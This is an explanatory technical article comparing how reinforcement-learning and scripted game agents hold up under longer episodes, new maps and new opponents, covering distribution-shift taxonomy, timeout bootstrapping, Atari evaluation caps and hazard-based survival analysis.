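# How Learned and Scripted Game Agents Hold Up Under Longer Episodes, New Maps and New Opponents

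## The two kinds of agent and the three kinds of change

A game-playing agent is a program that takes in what is happening in a game and chooses what one of the players does next. Programmers have two main ways of making one. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training: usually it is a neural network that has played the game a great many times, or has imitated recorded play, while an algorithm adjusted its internal numbers to make it score better. A scripted agent follows rules that a person wrote out, as plain if-then statements, a behaviour tree or a planner that searches ahead. (Programmatic policies, short programs that an automatic search finds, sit somewhere between the two.)

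Much research on learned agents scores them in exactly the game they trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes this about two widely used benchmarks, the Atari games and the MuJoCo physics tasks, and contrasts it with supervised learning, where researchers keep training and test data separate. Such a score doesn't show how the agent will do when the match runs twice as long, the map is new or the opponent plays in another style, and the same doubt applies to scripted agents.

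After any such change, we can ask which agent loses more of its performance and which agent then plays better. The agent that loses more can still be the better player, so these questions need separate answers, though they are easy to confuse.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent through rewards. The agent acts in an environment, which here is the game. At each step the game has a state, a complete description of the moment that includes where every character stands, where the walls are, and how much health and ammunition is left. The agent receives an observation, which may be the whole state or only part of it, such as the pixels on the screen. It then takes an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations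 into actions.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes one turn of this loop as $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $z_t$ is the agent's internal state, a summary of its observations so far. The environment then produces a new observation, which the agent uses to update the summary. In the simplest case, a Markov decision process, the observation reveals the full current state, so the summary can be that state itself, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A game with hidden information is harder because the agent needs some memory to act on what it can no longer see, such as an enemy who has just stepped behind a wall.

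An episode is one play-through, from a starting state to an ending or a cut-off. Simulators often impose a time limit, a number of steps after which they stop the episode whether or not the game has ended. Within an episode the agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_{t+i}$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward the agent receives $i$ steps after step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward discounted over 100 steps counts for about 37% of its original value, and one discounted over 500 steps counts for less than 1%. Kirk and colleagues explain that the undiscounted sum of rewards may have no finite value when a game has no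 fixed end, so researchers either fix the number of steps in an episode or discount. Both choices affect how far ahead a reward still matters to the trained agent.

A policy maps observations to actions and doesn't have to be trained, so a script is a policy too. The same terms therefore describe both kinds of agent, and researchers can measure the return of either.

### One decision, made by rules and by a network

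A behaviour tree is a way to organise how a character switches between tasks. The game industry developed the format to keep the control code of its computer-run characters modular, and *Learning and Executing Re-usable Behaviour Trees from Natural Language Instruction* (2021) lists Unreal Engine, CryEngine and Unity3D among the game-making tools that offer it. The standard textbook is by Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, and its account of the mechanism is short. A signal called a tick starts at the root of the tree, at a regular frequency, and travels down to the leaves. Some leaves are conditions, which check a fact and return Success or Failure. The others are actions, which make the character do something and return Running until they finish. The nodes in between route the tick:

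- A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback also goes from left to right, but stops at the first child that returns Success or Running. It fails only if all of them fail.

Colledanchise and Ögren build a small tree for Pac-Man. Its root can be a fallback whose left child is a sequence of the condition *Ghost Close* and the action *Avoid Ghost*, and whose right child is the action *Eat Pills*. Suppose a ghost is three squares to the left of Pac-Man and the programmer has defined "close" as five squares or fewer. The tick passes from the root through the sequence to *Ghost Close*. The ghost is close enough, so the condition returns Success and the sequence ticks *Avoid Ghost*. That action picks the move that leaves Pac-Man farthest from the ghosts, which is to the right,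 and returns Running. The sequence then returns Running, and the fallback does the same without ticking *Eat Pills*.

The process starts afresh on the next step because each tick is independent, according to *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024). Once the ghost is six squares away, *Ghost Close* returns Failure, so the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to *Eat Pills*. A plain tree like this carries nothing over between steps, but some trees contain nodes with memory, which skip children that have already finished, so past steps can affect the current one.

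The learned agents come from *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained deep Q-networks on Amidar, an Atari game closely related to Pac-Man. Players walk along the lines of a grid, earn points the first time they cover each segment and die on contact with any of five enemies. A deep Q-network estimates the discounted return that would follow each possible action.

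Suppose such a network, trained on Pac-Man, is in the same spot, with the ghost three squares to the left. Its input is four greyscale images, the current screen and the three before it, which together show which way things are moving. Its layers of arithmetic turn the pixels into one number for each movement, such as 6.8 for right, 4.1 for up and 1.2 for left. The agent chooses the movement with the highest number, so it goes right.

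Both agents therefore make the same move, but no line in the network corresponds to *Ghost Close*. Whatever does that job is spread across weights that training adjusted using only the screens that came up in training. To test how narrow the result can be, Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar so that they could edit the board, then started a trained agent from its usual position with one line segment already filled in. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, although the level was, if anything, nearer to completion. In further tests, with one to four segments filled in or a different starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had traversed a single segment.

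This 2018 study tested one architecture on one game, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is. The collapse was also partly due to narrow training. When the researchers made an agent take 50 random actions at the start of each training episode, its reward on the altered boards almost doubled.

A script with an *Eat Pills* rule would presumably have coped with one missing pill. But the comparison is uneven because the behaviour tree reads the ghost's position directly from the game's variables, while the network has to extract it from pixels. A script that had to find the ghost in an image would need a recognition stage, which would have its own failures. When a scripted agent holds up better than a learned one, its better input may explain as much of the difference as its hand-written rules do.

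### What a script was fitted to

The programmer most likely chose five squares for *Ghost Close* by running the tree in a maze, watching Pac-Man flee too late or too often, and adjusting the number. Five suits that maze and the speed of those ghosts. Another number would be better in a maze with longer corridors or against faster ghosts.

The actions have the same weakness. Colledanchise and Ögren's *Avoid Ghost* greedily maximises distance from the ghost, but they note that the finer points of Pac-Man depend on the maze's geometry, since the player has to stay out of dead ends and avoid getting caught between several ghosts. A greedy retreat works well where corridors loop back and badly where they end in a wall, so a programmer who tests only on looping mazes won't see the problem.

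A script also has a training distribution, which consists of the maps, opponents and match lengths on which its author tuned it. This claim is based on how people write scripts, not on an experiment. The parallel is loose because an author also knows general facts about the game, such as that ghosts are deadly in every maze, and may have written rules for situations that never arose in testing. For a fair comparison, the test maps must be held out for both agents, meaning that neither the training algorithm nor the script's author has worked with them.

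### Where each change enters

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained or tuned on and those of the test. The term covers a great deal, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to make it more exact by asking which part of the interaction changed. They split the probability of everything that happens in one step into factors:

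$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

From left to right, the factors describe the game's current state $s$, the observation $o$ the agent receives, the action $a$ it takes, the game's next state $s'$, and the reward $r$ that follows. Each of the five factors comes from a separate mechanism and can change on its own.

| Component | Factor | An example of a change |
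|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | Players start in other corners of the map |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | The camera hangs lower and shows less |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | The same network runs with coarser numerical precision |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Ice on the floor makes characters slide |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | Capturing a flag earns three points instead of one |

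Only the initial state of an episode has its own mechanism, the first factor $p(s_0)$. Every later state results from the dynamics and what has happened so far. Wibowo and colleagues also insist that a shift is a change in a mechanism, not just in how the data looks. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule change the picture at every step without causing a shift. If they begin to move two cells at a time, the dynamics have shifted.

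**New terrain** can fall under two of the five. Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that stays fixed during the episode as part of the initial state, so moving a maze's walls between episodes is an initial-state shift, while the rule that walls block movement stays the same. Terrain with different physics is a change in the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues make a similar distinction for self-driving cars, where a new location changes the initial states and a new road surface changes the transitions. Games often change both together. Wibowo and colleagues classify an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2024) in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter *Doom*, where the task switched from defending a line in a rectangular map to defending a point in a circular one. The switch also changed the ammunition supply and the toughness of the monsters.

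The classification depends on what the state includes. If the state contained only the player's coordinates, the same action from the same square would lead somewhere else after a wall was added, so adding the wall would then count as a shift in dynamics.

**A new opponent** leaves the rules of the game alone and still changes the dynamics from the agent's side. In a two-player game the next state depends on both players' actions. Write $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ for the rules, with $b$ the opponent's action, and $\mu(b \mid s)$ for the opponent's policy. What the agent faces is an average over the opponent's choices:

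$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Suppose stepping through a certain doorway leads to capture whenever the opponent guards it. If the training opponent guards it 10% of the time, the step is usually worth taking. Against an opponent that guards it 70% of the time, the same step from the same position usually ends in capture, although $T$ has not changed.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent can treat the other players as part of its environment while their policies stay fixed. The problem is then an ordinary single-agent one, and replacing one fixed opponent with another therefore amounts to changing the environment. The reward can change as well as the transitions, since in many games it depends on what both players do. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement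 Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a policy that has come to favour scissors against an opponent who favours paper loses its advantage once that opponent adapts.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how to classify this case. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) separates changes that other agents cause from changes in the environment itself. Wibowo and colleagues hold that the classification depends on whether one describes the game from a single player's position or models all the players jointly. A test of one frozen agent is most naturally described from the single player's position. The same issue arises with teammates. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) treats replacing one agent in a team with another as a distribution shift.

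**A longer episode** fits the scheme least well, because it may alter none of the five components. For example, an agent might train with a time limit of 1,000 steps and then play for 5,000 on the same map, against the same opponent, under the same rules. No mechanism has changed, so no shift has occurred under Wibowo and colleagues' definition. They class differences in the states an agent visits after the start as consequences of other things.

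Yet at step 3,000 the agent may well be in a position unlike any in its training. It may have run out of ammunition, for example, or one side may have built an army larger than any that could be built in 1,000 steps. Witty and colleagues call a state unreachable if no policy is likely to arrive there from the starting states. If training episodes end at 1,000 steps, every state that takes longer to reach is unreachable in training, however much the agent explores. The broader definition of distribution shift, a difference between training and test conditions, covers this case.

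Sometimes a longer limit does change a component. If the screen shows the time remaining, the clock starts from a number that never appeared in training. If the side with more points wins when time runs out, the new limit changes when the game gives the reward.

How much does it matter which component changes? Wibowo and colleagues ran a test in a 30 × 30 grid world in which an agent had to reach a target. They changed one component at a time after 250 of 400 episodes and let learning continue. When obstacles that had stood still began to move, the average success rate of DQN, a standard training algorithm, went from 96% before the change to 80% after it, while that of PPO, another standard one, went from 73% to 46%. When the researchers instead displaced the agent's field of view by one cell along each axis, DQN fell from 96% to 44% and PPO edged up from 73% to 76%. The better agent after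 the change was DQN in one case and PPO in the other. These are averages over five runs, with wide variation between runs, and since the agents went on learning they measure adaptation as well as robustness. (The same paper condenses such results into a composite "shift adaptation score".)

Even within one component, the damage varies widely. Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed published results from CARLA, a driving simulator, where a method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training. Its return was 98 under mildly different weather and 3.3 on new road layouts, though they classify both changes as initial-state shifts.

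### Drop and retention

Two measures describe how much an agent's score falls after a shift. The drop is the score before the shift minus the score after it, and retention is the score after divided by the score before. In an invented example, a learned agent wins 90% of its matches on familiar maps and 45% on new ones, while a script goes from 60% to 54%. The learned agent drops 45 points and retains 50% of its score, while the script drops 6 points and retains 90%. If the learned agent had won 65% on the new maps instead, it would still have the larger drop and the lower retention, but it would win more often than the script there.

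| Agent | Before | After | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 0.90 |
| Learned agent, first version | 90% | 45% | 45 points | 0.50 |
| Learned agent, second version | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 0.72 |

In both versions, the learned agent's win rate drops far more than the script's. In the first, the learned agent also ends up as the worse player. In the second, its drop is four times as large as the script's, but it still wins 65% of its games, compared with 54% for the script, so it is the better choice for the new maps.

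The learned agent starts 30 points ahead, so it stays ahead as long as its drop exceeds the script's by less than 30 points. The excess is 39 points in the first version, which puts the learned agent behind, and 19 in the second, which keeps it ahead. To finish ahead, the learned agent must retain more than 54/90, or 0.60, of its starting score.

The CARLA results contain real examples of both outcomes, for two learned agents. In mildly changed weather, a method called PIE-G fell from about 90 to 57 and one called DrQ from about 38 to 32. PIE-G lost much more and was still far better. On new road layouts PIE-G scored 12 and DrQ 16, so there the order reversed. (The starting figures are approximate, because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves.)

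Researchers often report the drop as the generalisation gap, but Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. An agent that plays at random does about equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that some methods for generating training levels also produced trained agents with small gaps, because the agents did poorly on both the reference training levels and the test levels.

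If the eventual use will differ from the benchmark, there is an argument for preferring the agent with the smaller gap, even at a lower test score, because its behaviour is more predictable. This seems right when a bad surprise would be worse than a mediocre result. But it assumes that an agent that stayed steady under the tested change will stay steady under the next one, and the grid-world figures are a reason for caution about that.

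A single before-and-after comparison also tests only one size of shift. Fujimoto and colleagues draw a hypothetical chart of three agents under a steadily worsening shift. All three have the same average return, but the one that starts highest finishes lowest, and an evaluator who stopped early would have chosen it.

Measuring retention requires a score with a meaningful zero, which win rates have but game points often lack. On the new CARLA roads, for example, one method's return fell slightly below zero, so its loss was more than 100%, which is hard to interpret.

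Both measures reflect the difficulty of the new conditions as well as the agent's weakness. A board with segments already filled in, for example, offers fewer points to any agent. To account for this, Witty and colleagues trained further agents directly on the altered boards. These agents earned 77% of what the original agent earned on the normal board when segments were filled in, and 90% when starting positions were random. By that comparison, only the part of the loss beyond roughly a quarter of the normal reward counts as a failure to generalise on the filled boards.

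## Longer episodes: what the training time limit does to a policy

Some failures in long matches develop during play, as small errors accumulate and the agent's memory drifts. Others are already in the policy when the match begins because of the training time limit, and especially because of how the training algorithm handles episodes that the simulator stops when they could have continued.

### A cut-off mistaken for an ending

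Many training algorithms learn a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the discounted return the agent can expect from state $s$. After each step, the algorithm computes a target and moves $V(s)$ towards it. On an ordinary step, the target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. When the game really ends, say because the character dies, no more rewards can follow, so the target is $r$ alone.

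At a timeout the simulator stops too, but the character is still alive. The algorithm can use either target:

$$\text{timeout as an ending: } r \qquad\qquad \text{timeout as an interruption: } r + \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose a character earns 1 point per step for as long as it survives, and nothing threatens it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its position is worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. If the simulator cuts the episode off there, an algorithm that treats the cutoff as the end of the game uses a target of 1, while one that adds the discounted value of the next state uses $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. The first algorithm moves its estimate of the position's value towards 1 on the last step of an episode and towards a much higher number on every other step. The agent's observations don't include the time remaining, so the estimate settles somewhere in between.

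If the cut-off looks to the agent like a 1-in-200 chance of ending on any step, the estimate settles where $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.995 \times V$, so $V$ is about 67. The agent's effective discount factor is about 0.985 instead of 0.99.

This can change which action looks best, because it lowers the value of late rewards more than early ones. Suppose the character can instead spend 50 steps earning nothing while it builds a second base, and then earn 2 points per step. At the true discount this plan is worth 121, against 100 for carrying on as before. At the distorted discount it is worth 63, against 67, so the agent won't build the base.

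Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, called this treatment of timeouts a common mistake and named the remedy partial-episode bootstrapping. The algorithm uses $r$ alone when the game itself ends, and $r + \gamma V(s')$ when the time limit or any other interruption from outside the game cuts the episode off. Here $s'$ must be the state at the cut-off, not the first state of the next episode.

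Bootstrapping depends on how accurate the estimate $V(s')$ is. It corrects the goal the agent trains towards, but it doesn't give the agent any experience of step 3,000. If every episode starts from the same place, the agent may never see much of what lies beyond the cut-off, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough to cover it.

Gym, the toolkit they used, had to be modified to report to the algorithm which episodes had timed out. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two flags after each step, "terminated" for a real ending and "truncated" for a cut-off. Training libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 use this information to bootstrap at timeouts. But a custom training loop that merges the flags into a single "done" will still treat timeouts as real endings.

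### When the agent should know the time

Some matches really end at the time limit, as in football. In those matches, $r$ alone is the correct target on the last step, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Without it, the agent can't distinguish positions that differ only in the time left, although the best move may differ.

Pardo and colleagues show this with a two-state game. The agent starts in the first state, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to the second and earn 1 point. The second state is a trap where the agent loses 1 point per step. The best strategy is to stay until the last step and then jump, for a total of 1. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't do that, and its best policy is never to jump, for a total of 0.

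In another of their games, the agent sits in a queue of cars, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward with 80% probability but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. Agents that were told how much time remained learned to overtake when they were running late, while agents without that information settled on a mix of staying and overtaking that depended only on position.

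The two remedies produce different policies in a small grid world with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the episode stops after three steps. The agent given the time went to the nearer goal if it could arrive in time and otherwise stood still. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50, which is right if the three-step limit applies only during training. The standard agent, with neither remedy, headed for the nearer goal even when it couldn't reach it in time, so its policy was wrong with or without the limit.

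The agent should therefore see the clock if the time limit is part of the game. If the limit is there only to give training more variety, the algorithm should bootstrap through it instead. Showing the agent the clock has a drawback when the limit later changes. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and staying up. Agents trained there with a clock and a 300-step limit learned to throw themselves forward at the end to gain a little distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish" and point out that the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

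### Trained short, tested long

To test how the bootstrapping error affects long episodes, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents with PPO on episodes of at most 200 steps, then tested them with a limit of a million steps. They did 40 training runs with standard PPO and 40 with partial-episode bootstrapping. The best standard agent stayed up for 7,238 steps, in a single run. The agents trained with bootstrapping reached the full million steps seven times, hopping for more than two hours each time.

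The second task had no natural ending. The agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to a target, earned 1 point when the cube arrived, and then got a new target. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. In a single test episode, agents trained with standard PPO reached at most 21 targets, or roughly one every 48 steps, and agents trained with bootstrapping reached at most 36, or roughly one every 28 steps.

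| Task | Training limit | Test limit | Best result, standard PPO | Best result, with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 200 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 7,238 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| Cube pusher | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 21 targets | 36 targets |

These results are best cases. The paper gives the averages only as curves, which also favour bootstrapping by a wide margin. Seven of the corrected agents lasted the full million steps, but most fell sooner. Both tasks are physics exercises without an opponent, and the study used one training algorithm, so the size of the benefit in a competitive game is unknown.

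The Hopper result also shows why test length matters. In a 200-step test, a robot that would fall at step 250 can score as well as one that would hop for two hours.

### How far ahead the agent looks

A longer training limit lets the agent see later stages of the game, but how far ahead it plans depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, not on the limit. A steady reward of 1 point per step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. People often take this number as the agent's horizon, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

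The effective horizon set by a discount factor can be only a few seconds of play. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) trained Atari agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives a horizon of about 100 actions. The agents chose an action every five frames, so at 60 frames per second this horizon was about eight seconds, while an episode could last five minutes. Their scores were undiscounted sums over the whole episode. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally get higher undiscounted scores when trained with discounting, because it discourages them from putting off scoring.

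The closer the discount factor $\gamma$ is to 1, the more a mishandled timeout distorts the values of earlier states. If the reward per step is constant, a state 300 steps before the cut-off loses about 5% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 74% at $\gamma = 0.999$. When Pardo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 in Hopper, standard PPO without a clock became unstable, and its agents learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. A developer who wants an agent to plan for a longer match should therefore correct the timeouts before raising the discount factor.

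### Evaluation caps on Atari games

The time limit in the test can change a score even if the agent plays exactly as before. Machado and colleagues' evaluation protocol stopped every Atari episode after five minutes, or 18,000 frames, but they didn't test the effect of this limit. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) tested it because most other recent papers allowed 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a trained agent never dies, the score grows almost in proportion to the time allowed, so the 30-minute score is about six times the five-minute one.

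A time limit can also hide differences between agents. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, three leading algorithms had almost identical published scores because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues thought the highest published score on Atlantis, 2,311,815 for PPO, was almost certainly an error, since it seemed impossible to score that much in 30 minutes.

They then trained two agents, Rainbow and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN, without a cap on episode length. Rainbow adds six improvements to DQN. They recorded each agent's scores at five minutes, at 30 minutes and with no limit. On their scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, which often took hours to set.

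| Agent | Measure over 58 games | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow | Mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow | Games above the human record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Games above the human record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Removing the cap raised Rainbow's mean score by 65% and Rainbow-IQN's by 75%, but the medians rose by only about 20% because most of the gain came from a few games in which the agent never stops scoring. These endless games count as 200% of the record in the mean. Rainbow-IQN was ahead under every limit, and removing the cap widened its lead in the mean from under 3 points to over 6. Asteroids accounts for about half of the final lead, because Rainbow-IQN played it indefinitely in all five of its training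 runs and Rainbow in none.

The agents had trained without a time limit, so these results don't measure a drop in performance. They do show that raw scores from before and after can't be compared if the two tests run for different lengths of time. An agent that scores 1,000 points in five minutes and 3,000 in thirty has a higher total in the longer test but half the average scoring rate.

Longer tests also expose faults in the simulator. In BattleZone the emulator sometimes got stuck, and 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. In Asterix the score counter rolled over at a million, which the agent received as a penalty of a million points, so a weaker agent could end up with a higher reported score. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend stopping an episode after five minutes without reward and not capping its total length, though in practice they used a cap of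 100 hours. The five-minute rule doesn't end the episode if an agent has found a loop of small rewards. In Bank Heist, their agent kept collecting the same reappearing bonus until the game timed out.

Later work also measured agents against human world records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists Agent57, which trained on 100 billion frames, at 118% of the human record on Alien and 28% on Amidar. Such figures can be compared across papers only if the papers use the same time limit.

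### The Tape benchmark

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) is a more recent test that changes episode length directly. The game is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. On every step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row. The agent succeeds if it turns every cell to 0. Pan trained seven kinds of agent with a limit of 32 steps, then tested them with limits of 32 and 64 steps on both the training rules and held-out rules.

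In the paper's table, success rates at the longer limit show a relative fall of 4–6% on the training rules and 14–15% on the held-out rules. DQN, for example, falls from 7.3% to 7.0% on the training rules and from 4.8% to 4.1% on the held-out rules. The paper's text gives the fall in performance as 10–20%, which the table supports only for the held-out rules.

These success rates are all low. The best agent succeeds in 8.2% of episodes under its training conditions, and each drop is less than one percentage point. The table also reports the final distance from the goal, but in every row this equals 1 minus the success rate, so it adds no information.

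The fall in success is odd because an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so an agent that played its first 32 steps as before could only gain from having 32 more. Apart from chance, a fall means that the agents played those first steps differently. A likely reason is that the agent sees the fraction of the episode that has passed, which at step 16 is 0.5 under the training limit and 0.25 under the longer one. Pan attributes the fall to strategies that depend on the time limit, and this change in the fraction could cause it even if the agents had no trouble with long episodes as such. The benchmark is weak evidence either way because success is so rare.

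### What a script can and cannot get wrong

None of these experiments included a script, so they can't show whether scripts lose less in longer episodes or play better in them. But some of the faults can only come from training. A hand-written rule has no value estimate that a timeout could corrupt, and it wasn't shaped by a discount factor. A plain behaviour tree that never reads the clock does the same thing in the same state at step 100 and at step 3,000, whatever the limit.

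A time limit can still affect a scripted agent through the programmer's tuning. Suppose a programmer tunes the number of workers in a strategy game by running 1,000-turn matches and keeping the setting that wins most. Workers cost money early and repay it late, so this setting will be too low for longer matches. This is the same bias against late rewards that the mishandled timeout produces. A scripted planner that searches a fixed number of moves ahead also has a horizon, and longer matches don't extend it.

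Rules that refer to time cause more direct trouble. A script might send its whole army to attack at turn 900 because its author expected the match to end at turn 1,000. If the limit is 5,000, the army is gone with 4,100 turns left, like the Hopper robot after its photo finish. Writing the rule as "attack when 90% of the match has passed" moves the attack to turn 4,500. But a similar rule, "build up the economy for the first 20%", now lasts 1,000 turns instead of 200, so an opponent who attacks at turn 300 will find no defenders.

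An opening build order, a fixed list of what to construct first, causes a different problem in longer matches because it runs out. If it covers most of a 1,000-turn match, the programmer has hardly tested the rules that take over afterwards, yet the agent relies on them for most of a much longer match. Faults of this kind are easy to repair because the programmer can find the line with the turn number and change it, whereas a learned agent that has picked up the wrong time limit usually needs more training.

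## Longer episodes: how errors and memory build up

An agent can score lower in longer episodes even if it plays equally well throughout, because a longer match gives it more chances to fail. Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of making a fatal mistake on each step. Its probability of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, but its probability of surviving 5,000 steps is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%.

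The hazard is the chance that an agent fails on the next step, given that it has survived so far. An agent degrades only if its hazard rises as the match goes on. A frozen policy applies the same rule throughout, so any rise must come from the situations the agent gets into or from the contents of its memory.

### Constant and rising hazard

The table compares three invented agents. A and B have constant hazards, and C becomes more error-prone after step 1,000.

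| Agent | Hazard per step | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 37% | 0.7% |
| B | 0.0005 | 61% | 8.2% |
| C | 0.0002 up to step 1,000, then 0.001 | 82% | 1.5% |

B drops 52 points and A only 36, although B is better at both lengths and neither agent has degraded. C has degraded, and B overtakes it at step 1,600. If C were a learned agent and B a script, the learned agent would do better in a 1,000-step test and the script would do better in a 5,000-step test.

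To tell a constant hazard from a rising one, a tester needs to know when each run failed. The simplest method is to split the match into blocks and divide the number of failures in each block by the number of runs still going at its start. Out of 1,000 runs by agent A, about 368 are left after 1,000 steps, 135 after 2,000 and 50 after 3,000, so each block loses about 63% of the runs that entered it. On a logarithmic scale, this survival curve is a straight line, while a rising hazard would bend it downwards. Few runs reach the late blocks, so a tester needs to start with many to measure the hazard there.

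Runs that are still going when the simulator stops them need separate treatment because their failure times are unknown. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the standard method to language-model agents in 20-step episodes, where the event of interest was a claim that ended the agent's participation. The study treated agents that reached step 20 without a claim as censored, so they contributed information only up to that step. It drew Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate survival from such data, and fitted a logistic regression with a separate term for each step. In a game, roughly equal step terms would indicate a constant hazard.

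Mixing easy and hard maps can hide degradation. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.002 on half the maps and 0.0002 on the other half. The pooled hazard starts at 0.0011 and falls to about 0.00045 by step 1,000, because most runs on the hard maps have ended by then. The agent seems to improve although its hazard hasn't changed on any map. The pooled hazard could fall even if the hazard rose slowly on every map.

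Researchers have run into this problem with language-model agents on software tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these agents have a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task. In 2026 he concluded instead that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curves.

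Zhao's alternative uses repeated runs on the same map. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, one run survives $t$ steps with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Two independent runs both survive $t$ steps with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, the same as the probability that one run survives $2t$ steps. This equality holds on every map, so it also holds for the average over maps. If two runs both survive $t$ steps less often than one run survives $2t$, the hazard falls over time. If they both survive more often, the hazard rises, provided that the maps differ only in how dangerous they are.

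If failures can happen only after step 1,000, two 1,000-step runs will always both survive, but a single 2,000-step run may well fail.

Zhao applied the test to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in an earlier data release, the results suggested a rising hazard. In a newer release, that finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from actual attempts. The analysis also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Game testers can measure hazard more easily because they can see the exact step at which a run fails. They can also play each map many times and calculate its hazard separately.

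### How small mistakes compound

Imitation learning is the classic case of a rising failure rate. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict which action an expert would take in the states the expert visits. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in those states, and each bad step costs at most 1 point. After its first mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, so the demonstrations offer no guidance. In the worst case, every remaining step goes wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode then costs $T-t+1$ points, and the expected total is at most

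$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the sum is about 0.5 points for 100 steps and 50 for 1,000, so an agent can lose a hundred times as many points in an episode ten times as long. If each mistake affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.1 points. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, and notes that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

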